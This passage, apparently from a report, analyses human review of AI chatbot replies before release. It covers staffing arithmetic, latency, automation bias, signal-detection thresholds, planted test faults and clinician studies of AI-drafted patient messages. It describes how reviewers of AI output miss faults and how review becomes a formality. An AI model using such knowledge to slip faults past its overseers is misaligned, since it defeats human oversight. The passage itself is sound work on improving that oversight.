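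The true figure is probably higher now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when OpenAI gave the 2.5 billion figure, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If traffic had grown only in proportion to the number of users, about 2.5 million reviewers would be needed. This estimate is rough because the two user counts may not cover the same period of activity.

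Health messages are a fairer test, because nobody proposes to have a professional read every message. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations, and much of that is presumably recipes and emails. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. Five per cent of 2.5 billion messages a day is 125 million. At a minute each, reading them would take about 87,000 clinicians at any moment, or about 365,000 employed in total.

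OpenAI also puts these messages at "billions" each week, but 125 million a day is only 875 million a week. Total traffic may have grown a great deal by then, or OpenAI may have counted the chatbot's replies too. If people were sending two billion health messages a week, reviewing them would take closer to 200,000 clinicians. Many health messages ask for general information or concern insurance, so a rule like Anthropic's would exempt some of them.

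The clinicians would also have to work outside ordinary hours. OpenAI found that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside 8am to 5pm local time. That window covers only nine hours, so the conversations are spread over most of the day, and most of the reviewing would fall in the evening, at night and in the early morning.

### How long people will wait

A minute is a very long wait by the standards of current chatbots. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) timed replies from OpenAI and DeepSeek models in a chat tool that researchers can embed in web surveys. When the software streamed the text, displaying words as the model produced them, the first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds. Without streaming, the median was 1.29 to 3.09 seconds. In the worst combination of model, device and traffic,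 however, one reply in 20 took more than 20 seconds to start appearing, even with streaming.

Review before release rules out streaming, so users can't start reading while the model is still writing. The reviewer could read along as the model writes, but that would save only a few seconds.

Evidence suggests that people tolerate delays in text conversations better than one might expect, though older research on computer response times set short limits. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rough thresholds from that research. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within a second preserves the flow of thought, and after about ten seconds attention wanders. One early analysis found that a pause of about four seconds could disrupt a dialogue. Human review would take much longer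 than any of these.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the thresholds hold for language models. They recruited 240 American adults online and gave them either creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, or advice tasks, such as weighing a job offer. An assistant running on GPT-4o began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. The longer waits did not significantly change how many prompts people sent. People rated the slower assistant as more thoughtful, giving it 6.09 out of 7 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20 seconds, compared with 5.76 at 2 seconds. About 80% of those who waited 20 seconds noticed the delay, but few people called the delays frustrating, and some took them as a sign that the AI was thinking.

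So chat users do seem to tolerate some delay. But the longest wait in the experiment was 20 seconds, a third of the minute that review adds. The participants were also paid to finish the tasks, whereas someone worried about a drug interaction can close the window and ask another chatbot. An operator might try to fit review into 20 seconds, which would cut the number of reviewers needed to 56. But those reviewers would have to skim, because finishing a 250-word reply in that time means reading 750 words a minute.

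The same model wrote the replies in all three groups, yet people rated them more thoughtful when they arrived later. If delay alone has this effect, a service that makes users wait for a clinician's approval may seem more careful than it is, whether or not the clinician reads the replies. Tan and colleagues did not find that delay changed how much people trusted the information, so the effect may be small.

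People are much less tolerant of delays in speech than in text. In ordinary conversation the gap between speakers is typically about a fifth of a second, less time than it takes to read a line of text. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested spoken conversations with animated characters, using delays of several lengths. With longer delays, people found the characters less engaging and less competent, felt more uncomfortable, and were less willing to talk to them again. This contrasts with the finding for text, perhaps because a silence in speech usually means something has gone wrong.

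A voice assistant's words also reach the user as the system speaks them, so a reviewer can't check a complete answer unless the operator holds it back. A 75-word answer takes about 30 seconds to say, and a reviewer needs nearly 20 to read it. The user would hear nothing during that time, and a phrase like "let me check that" would fill perhaps two seconds of it. Live radio can run a few seconds behind so that a producer can cut a remark, and listeners never notice because they aren't answering. In a conversation, the user would have to wait through the same delay at every turn.

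### When the sums work out

The figures are very different for a small service. Suppose a hospital's chatbot drafts 20 replies an hour about patients' medicines, and a pharmacist spends three minutes on each, long enough to open the patient's record. That is enough work to keep one pharmacist constantly busy. With two on duty, a third of the replies have to wait for review, the average wait across all replies is a minute, and patients get their answers after about four minutes. Many hospitals could presumably afford two pharmacists for this.

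If patients will accept a half-hour wait, one pharmacist is nearly enough. At 18 replies an hour, the pharmacist reads for 54 minutes of every hour, and the average reply waits 27 minutes before a three-minute review. Staffing is easier still if patients will wait until the next day, because overnight questions can be left for the morning shift. Longer waits even out the busy hours and reduce the need for spare staff, but they don't reduce the reading. Ten thousand replies an hour, all day long, still require 167 people, whether the answers go out after a minute or a week.

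Whether review is worth the time depends on how much harm a faulty reply could do. With a fault rate of 1 in 100 and a catch rate of 60%, the health chatbot's reviewers would stop 60 faulty replies in each hour of traffic. That would take 167 hours of work, or about 2.8 hours of a clinician's time per fault stopped. The time is well spent if the fault is a tenfold error in the dose of a blood thinner, but probably not if it is a muddled sentence about a cold remedy. As models improve, each catch takes more work. At a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same catch rate, stopping one faulty reply takes about 28 hours.

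Users also have to wait at every turn. Someone may be happy to wait half an hour for one answer about their tablets, but a conversation with ten such replies would take five hours. Such a service works best when the patient puts the symptoms, medicines and question into one message and gets one full answer back, which is more like exchanging letters than chatting.

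## Why attentive reviewers miss faults

The hospital pharmacist who spends three minutes on each reply has time to open the patient's record and look up a dose. Some faulty replies will still get past, because seeing the chatbot's answer first makes it harder to think of a different one, and staying suspicious is harder when the answers are nearly always right.

### Following the machine, and not looking

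Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Suppose a user mentions kidney disease, and four messages later the health chatbot says that ibuprofen is fine with blood pressure tablets. A reviewer who approves the reply without scrolling up makes an error of commission. If the reviewer instead relies on software that highlights doubtful passages, and passes over the reply because nothing in it is highlighted, the reviewer makes an error of omission.

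Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center ran the founding experiments in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

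The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students guessed on average that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so a general suspicion of the machine wasn't enough to make them check it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Yet the aid raised the overall number of correct responses from about 84 in 100 to about 89, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the new errors.

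The experiment may exaggerate the problem for chatbot reviewers, who have no joystick to handle. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency (failing to monitor a machine) and automation bias as overlapping results of misplaced attention. In a thesis surveying the field, Goddard adds that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, whereas automation bias can occur when a person has only one task.

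*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies. Its pooled analysis of four healthcare studies found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with no computer advice. If clinicians working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice.

The studies' results vary widely. Goddard cites an aviation study with 55% omission errors and no commission errors, whereas Skitka found more commission errors. Some studies found no automation bias. In one of these, people could easily dismiss the computer's false alarms because they looked unlike human mistakes. A language model's mistakes rarely stand out like that, because a wrong dose, for example, reads as fluently as a right one.

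### Ability and threshold

A reviewer may miss a faulty reply because it looks exactly like a good one, or because it looks slightly odd but not odd enough to stop. Signal detection theory separates these cases. Suppose each reply arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty replies arouse more suspicion on average, but some good replies arouse more than some faulty ones.

Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty replies from sound ones. (Doctors often use "sensitivity" for the catch rate itself, which is a different quantity.) The decision threshold, *k*, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer stops a reply. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of reply, and sound replies average zero, then

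catch rate = Φ(*d′* − *k*)

share of sound replies stopped = Φ(−*k*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Take reviewers with a *d′* of 2 and an hour of the health chatbot's traffic, with 100 faulty replies and 9,900 sound ones.

| Threshold *k* | Faulty replies caught | Sound replies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 1,571 |
| 2 | 50 | 225 |
| 3.3 | 10 | 5 |

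The reviewers' knowledge is the same in every row. All that changes is how much suspicion they need before they act.

The best threshold depends on the fault rate *f* and on *m*, the number of times worse it is to miss a fault than to stop a sound reply:

*k* = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *f*)/(*f* × *m*)] / *d′*.

With a fault rate of 1 in 100, reviewers who want to make the fewest mistakes (*m* = 1) should set the threshold *k* at 3.3, which lets 90% of faults through. If they consider a missed fault 100 times worse than a needless stop, the best threshold is about 1, and they catch 84% of faults. Employers therefore encourage reviewers to let faults through when they score them on overall accuracy or complain about needless stops.

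### Rare faults and long shifts

The formula implies that the threshold should rise as faults become rarer, and in experiments it does. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial images of luggage for particular objects. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1 in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases of breast cancer per 1,000 women screened in North America.

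*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift in radiologists and airport security officers did not differ significantly from the shift in novices. According to a leading theory, people also have a threshold for when to stop searching, and they reach it sooner when targets are rare. Someone reviewing a chatbot's reply might therefore skim the last paragraph.

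The true effect may be smaller. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to analyse. All of them involved images or displays, and a task such as searching an X-ray for a knife differs from checking a paragraph for a wrong dose.

The reverse happens in some sorting tasks. When people classify borderline items without feedback, they widen a category as its members become rare. A reviewer who rarely sees a dangerous reply might start to count clumsy ones as faulty. That would take up reviewers' time and lengthen waits, but it wouldn't let more faults through. Reviewing text resembles both kinds of task, so either shift seems possible.

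Attention also declines over time. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report when the pointer made an occasional double jump. They began to miss more jumps within the first half hour. But each jump was over in an instant, whereas a chatbot's reply stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so a reviewer whose mind has wandered can reread it.

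Mackworth's result may therefore overstate the decline, but fatigue probably still matters. Goddard reports that mental fatigue builds up with time on a task and increases both omission and commission errors. That supports the EDPS's advice to cap the workload of each shift.

### Checking a language model's text

Most of this evidence predates chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

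In recent experiments, people have judged text from language models, but with far more faults than a working service would produce. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants received three answers, two of which broke one of the given requirements. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students accepted or rejected eight writing suggestions from a language model, a set designed to include several types of flaw. These designs are efficient because participants don't spend time reading hundreds of sound answers. But someone who finds faults in much of what they read will presumably become more suspicious than someone who finds them in 1 reply in 100. The catch rate in such an experiment is therefore probably higher than a real review team's would be.

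An operator also can't tell how closely reviewers are checking from how much they say they trust the chatbot. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that changing a task can change how much people rely on AI without changing how much they say they trust it.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) used an AI model as the reviewer, which ruled out fatigue as a reason for missed errors. The model checked AI-written financial briefs and could look up lines in the companies' accounts, with each lookup taking a stated amount of time. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which covered every line. People may behave differently, but they face the same kind of error, and nobody can tell from the prose alone that a plausible figure is wrong. Similarly, a pharmacist who reads carefully but never opens a reference book could miss most wrong doses, except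 for drugs whose correct doses they know by heart.

The AI reviewer also checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common. That is sensible when each check takes time, but even a tireless reviewer may therefore look less closely as drafts improve.

### What gets through

With a fault rate of *f* and a catch rate of *c*, the share of replies that go out faulty is, as before, *f* × (1 − *c*). The chance that a conversation of ten replies contains at least one of them is then

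1 − [1 − *f* × (1 − *c*)]¹⁰,

provided that faults fall at random. With *f* at 1 in 100 and 10,000 replies an hour, the health chatbot's figures are as follows.

| Catch rate | Faulty replies sent per hour | Ten-reply conversations with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 9.6% |
| 30% | 70 | 6.8% |
| 60% | 40 | 3.9% |
| 70% | 30 | 3.0% |
| 93% | 7 | 0.7% |

The last two rows use the catch rates from Wolfe's luggage experiment for rare and common targets respectively. A team that caught 93% of faults in a trial where half the replies were faulty might catch only 70% in service, where faults are rarer, and so release more than four times as many faulty replies as the operator expected.

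The variables *f* and *c* probably aren't independent, though the formula makes them look that way. In the luggage experiment, when targets became 50 times rarer, missed targets fell only about twelvefold, from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%. Improving the model still reduces the number of faulty replies that reach users, but by less than the operator would expect from a constant catch rate.

### Remedies for the reviewer

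Asking the chatbot to explain its answers can backfire. Goddard describes research in which people relied more on a decision aid once they knew why it might err, even when the aid didn't deserve that trust. Sources seem more useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong answers if the model had listed its sources. A link to the relevant page of a drug reference would also help the pharmacist check the dose faster.

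Another approach, cognitive forcing, has reviewers answer first. The pharmacist would read the patient's question, note whether the drug is safe and at what dose, and only then see the chatbot's draft. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. It seems well suited to this problem because the reviewer forms a view before the draft can influence it. But the reviewer then does much of the work that the chatbot was supposed to save, which might be feasible in three minutes but hardly in one. Asking the reviewer a pointed question about the draft, such as which other medicines the patient takes, would take less time. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a language model's answers help them spot flawed claims.

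Some misses come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who keep answering "nothing there" get used to the response and may give it too soon. The operator could disable the approve button for the first ten seconds. This can prevent a reflexive click, but reviewers may not use the pause to check the reply. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay reduced the threshold shift, although the time limits in the studies they combined made no significant difference. *Errors in visual search*, a 2024 study, found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost random, and that little besides more time and attention was likely to reduce them.

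Training has a mixed record. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some participants in a flight simulation about automation bias and how to avoid it. These participants made fewer errors of commission but no fewer errors of omission, presumably because learning to doubt an instruction is easier than learning to notice that one is missing. Accountability may also help. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their accuracy reduced the bias.

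In the same crew experiment, pairs did no better than people working alone. If two reviewers each catch 60% of faults and their misses are independent, only 16 of the health chatbot's 100 faulty replies should get through. But the pairs worked side by side, and each person could leave the checking to the other. Two chatbot reviewers should therefore work separately, without seeing each other's verdicts. Even then, a second reviewer helps little with faults that neither would recognise, and the number of reviewers needed rises from 167 to 333.

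### Planting faults

Airports use software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. The EDPS's suggestion to plant simulated anomalies applies the same idea to AI oversight.

If *n* planted faults give a measured catch rate of *c*, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √[*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*].

With 100 planted faults and a measured catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. If the operator plants one fault for every 100 real replies, the team as a whole will judge 100 planted faults within an hour. A single reviewer, who reads about 54 replies an hour, will need nearly five 40-hour weeks to judge that many. The operator can therefore measure the team's catch rate quickly, but should wait for enough data before ranking or disciplining individual reviewers.

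The accuracy of the estimate depends on which faults are planted. A tenfold overdose is much easier to spot than a missing question about kidney disease, so a set of mostly overdoses would inflate the catch rate. Clinicians could build a better set from faults that earlier reviewers missed and someone found later, but it would still leave out any kind of fault that nobody has noticed yet.

Planted faults might also make reviewers more alert, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening each case twice. Short bursts of test cases look more promising. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block with many targets, and feedback on every answer, lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target, and the effect lasted into the next block, where targets were rare. Someone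 reviewing a chatbot's replies could start each shift with twenty practice replies, half of them faulty.

Giving reviewers feedback on every answer for the rest of the shift would probably be a mistake. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, rare targets led people to raise their thresholds more if they received feedback, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Some experimenters have lowered thresholds by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. An employer could try this, but reviewers would presumably stop believing the feedback once they found out.

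## What clinicians do with AI drafts and computer alerts

Many American clinicians already work under something like Anthropic's review clause. Their patients send questions through a portal, the messaging page of a hospital's record system. A language model drafts an answer, and a clinician edits, sends or discards it. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes. Review before release should be more likely to work here than in a live chatbot, because patients don't expect a reply within seconds and most of the queueing problems disappear.

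### Four planted errors

In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages and counted how many got past physicians. Their simulation, described in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, involved 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with AI-generated replies to edit before "sending".

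Four of the 18 drafts contained a significant error. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. Another overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis error. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

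Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, depending on the error, sent the faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. An operator who counted edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those reviews as successes.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 physicians who considered them safe had just sent a patient a message containing an error, so asking reviewers whether a system is safe is a poor way to assess its safety.

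Physicians may read more carefully in practice than in a simulation, where no real patient could come to harm. But the simulation may also overstate how many errors they would catch, because more than a fifth of its drafts were faulty and people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare. The sample was also small, with 20 physicians and four errors giving only 80 judgments. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points even if all the judgments were independent, and four different errors could have produced quite a different catch rate. Still, a third is the nearest thing to a measured catch rate for this task, and it suggests that the 60% in this report's earlier examples may be too high.

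### How a draft steers the reviewer

A reviewer can also fix the worst problems in a draft and still send something different from what they would have written. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, had GPT-4 generate 100 scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question from the patient. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own answers and later edited GPT-4's. The edited answers were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the answers the doctors had written themselves.

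Some of that was deliberate, because the doctors seem to have valued the drafts' background information. They judged 58% of the drafts fit to send unedited, but 7.1% could have put the patient at risk if nobody edited them, and 0.6% carried a risk of death, usually because GPT-4 hadn't told the patient to seek care urgently. Newer models probably make such mistakes less often.

Experiments with wrong advice show how strongly advice can sway clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

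| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, which supports rules that require a qualified reviewer. But even the very experienced radiologists got most of those mammograms wrong. The effect may be smaller for written replies, because rating mammograms involves judgment about borderline images, and a radiologist can't look up the answer as a pharmacist can look up a dose.

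Other studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions and wrong advice reduced accuracy below that of people working alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading answer from a model often kept their original diagnosis or switched to a worse one. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect, though the estimates are so imprecise that only their direction is informative. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of an assistant that makes suggestions during the consultation, also found a sign of overreliance.

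### Drafts in daily use

In real clinics, most AI drafts never reach a patient. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 staff at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The staff used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the 19.4% is presumably a share of the drafts for answered messages. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%.

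The New York results were typical. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, seven in live record systems. In the live studies that reported usage, clinicians used no more than about 20% of drafts on average. In one of these, they sent just 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and described similarly low adoption and a near-universal need for edits.

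This looks like the opposite of the simulation, where physicians sent so many faulty drafts unedited. Part of the explanation may be that a clinician in a live system can click "Start Blank Reply" and ignore the draft, which is a strong form of review because it probably removes the draft's faults along with everything else. However, these studies recorded clicks, edits, time spent and opinions, so they can't distinguish drafts discarded for being long-winded from drafts discarded for being dangerous. Nobody knows how many faults were in the drafts that clinicians did use.

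Slow correspondence also gives clinicians time to discard a draft and write their own reply. A reviewer who rejects a chatbot's draft has to write a new one while the user waits, so the reviewer is much more tempted to pass a mediocre reply.

Review doesn't save much time either. Hu and colleagues report no significant change in the time clinicians took to reply, and in one study clinicians spent longer reading. AI drafts were considerably longer than human replies in all the studies that compared lengths. Yet clinicians in some of the same studies felt less burdened and less exhausted, perhaps because editing a draft is less tiring than writing from scratch.

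The New York staff answered 6.76% faster with a draft. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds, which implies that a reply normally takes about five minutes. That is five times the 60 seconds assumed for the health chatbot. At five minutes a reply, 10,000 replies an hour would need 833 reviewers instead of 167.

### What the Dartmouth study measured

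Dartmouth researchers examined 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians. Dartmouth's announcement of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), says that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing their own. However, the researchers did not time anyone, and the announcement leaves measuring how long doctors spend editing to future work.

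*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates the amount of editing by comparing AI drafts with clinicians' replies. The study used about 144,000 conversations to train models and sets of 100 to 300 messages for the tests. For each test message, a language model counted the matching content in the draft and the reply. No clinician edited these drafts for a real patient, because the hospital didn't allow it.

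The measure combines two shares. If *p* is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and *r* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, the score is

2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

Suppose the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two match. Then *p* is 0.2, *r* is 0.4 and the score is about 0.27, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as 27% less editing than writing the reply from scratch. The best models in their study scored 0.25 to 0.26.

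When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24, so by this measure a good model's draft is as useful as a colleague's. Much of the editing reflects clinicians' different habits. For example, some like to tell patients what to do if symptoms get worse, while others think this burdens patients. The score is therefore weak evidence of how many drafts were wrong.

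In the study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but only 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training included such questions. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

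Review improved the message here, but the physician had to think of something missing from the draft. The ketoacidosis case required the same, and most physicians in the simulation failed to do it. A reviewer looking only for false statements would have found little to object to in either draft.

Some evidence favours combining human and machine. In one of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, retina specialists judged answers to 21 patient questions, and AI drafts edited by an expert scored best overall for quality. Experts also reported that these answers took them less time than writing unaided. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, says that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages. He guesses that a draft starts to help substantially when the physician has to change less than 30% of it.

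### Why review worked for dictated notes

The best evidence for review comes from an older technology, speech recognition. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes dictated by 144 physicians at two American health care organisations. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's meaning and so affect the patient's care.

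| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026), a review of AI note-taking, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as proof that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the improvement came from transcriptionists, who removed 91% of the significant errors. Physicians, who knew the patients and had far more medical training, removed about half of what remained.

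The transcriptionists' main advantage was the recording. They could check the text against what the physician had said, so they didn't need to judge whether a dose was medically sensible. Correcting text was also their whole job, and the software made more than seven errors per 100 words, so they found errors in nearly every note and kept expecting them.

Many of the errors were also easy to see. The software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", and "lamotrigine", an epilepsy drug, into "layman will try". Others, such as an added "no" that reversed a finding, were harder to spot without the audio. The transcriptionists could also take their time, and half the notes came back to the physician within about an hour.

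The physicians' signatures were less reassuring. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a visible blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Half the notes went unsigned for almost a day, but they spent most of that time waiting in an inbox, so the delay doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

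Modern note-taking software lacks some of the features that made its predecessor easy to check. It processes audio from the whole consultation, and a language model then writes a fluent summary. O'Kane and colleagues report that most of its errors are omissions, and that these may be particularly hard to find. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to the recording is a source document. If a hospital's chatbot restates a discharge letter or a drug leaflet, a reviewer can check its answer against the original, much as the transcriptionists did. Someone reviewing advice about a racing heart has no such document and must work out from the conversation what a good answer would have been.

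### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospital prescribing software reverses the roles by checking prescriptions that clinicians write. It shows an alert if it detects a problem such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, but clinicians usually override it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates for drug interaction alerts of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, still describes override rates that can exceed 90%.

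A high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. At one academic medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would therefore have overridden 92%, which is more than the median override rate elsewhere. The danger is that clinicians get into the habit of dismissing alerts and also dismiss the four or so per admission that matter. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily.

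Clinicians override better-targeted alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. Nearly all the overrides concerned patients with an earlier prescription or record of such a drug. For patients without one, clinicians overrode only 37 of 949 alerts, about 4%. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. Whether or not that was wise, they seem to have used judgment rather than dismissing the alerts automatically.

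The firmness of an alert matters at least as much. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a specialty hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned and warnings intercepted 54.2%, while clinicians heeded 1% of reminders (517 of 52,146). The levels covered different kinds of problem, so firmness doesn't explain the whole gap.

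An operator could have software highlight doubtful passages for the health chatbot's reviewers. If the highlights are frequent, usually wrong and easy to ignore, the reviewers will probably treat them the way those clinicians treated reminders.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A professional's approval can become a formality when volume is high and checking is optional in practice. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If they didn't match Cigna's list, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. According to internal documents ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

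Those denials took about 100 hours in total. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed denials in batches of 50 and never opened the patients' files, so the 1.2-second average may not describe time spent on any individual case.

Cigna disputed the account, describing PxDx as a simple sorting tool that involves no AI and helps it pay for routine tests and procedures faster. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is refused care. That timing matters because a patient who has already had the test faces a bill rather than an untreated illness, but it doesn't show whether a doctor reviewed the claim. The signatures couldn't have corrected errors in the sorting rules, so they added nothing to the accuracy of the decisions.

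The case shows that a company can employ licensed doctors, give them authority to disagree and record an approval for every case, and still have almost no review. However, it involves money and fixed rules, whereas a chatbot's reviewers would be reading prose. Nobody has published the share of those 300,000 denials that were wrong.

### When the reviewer is less accurate than the system

In diagnosis, we can no longer safely assume, as the discussion so far does, that a careful reviewer would know better than the machine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* in October, of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials.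 On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

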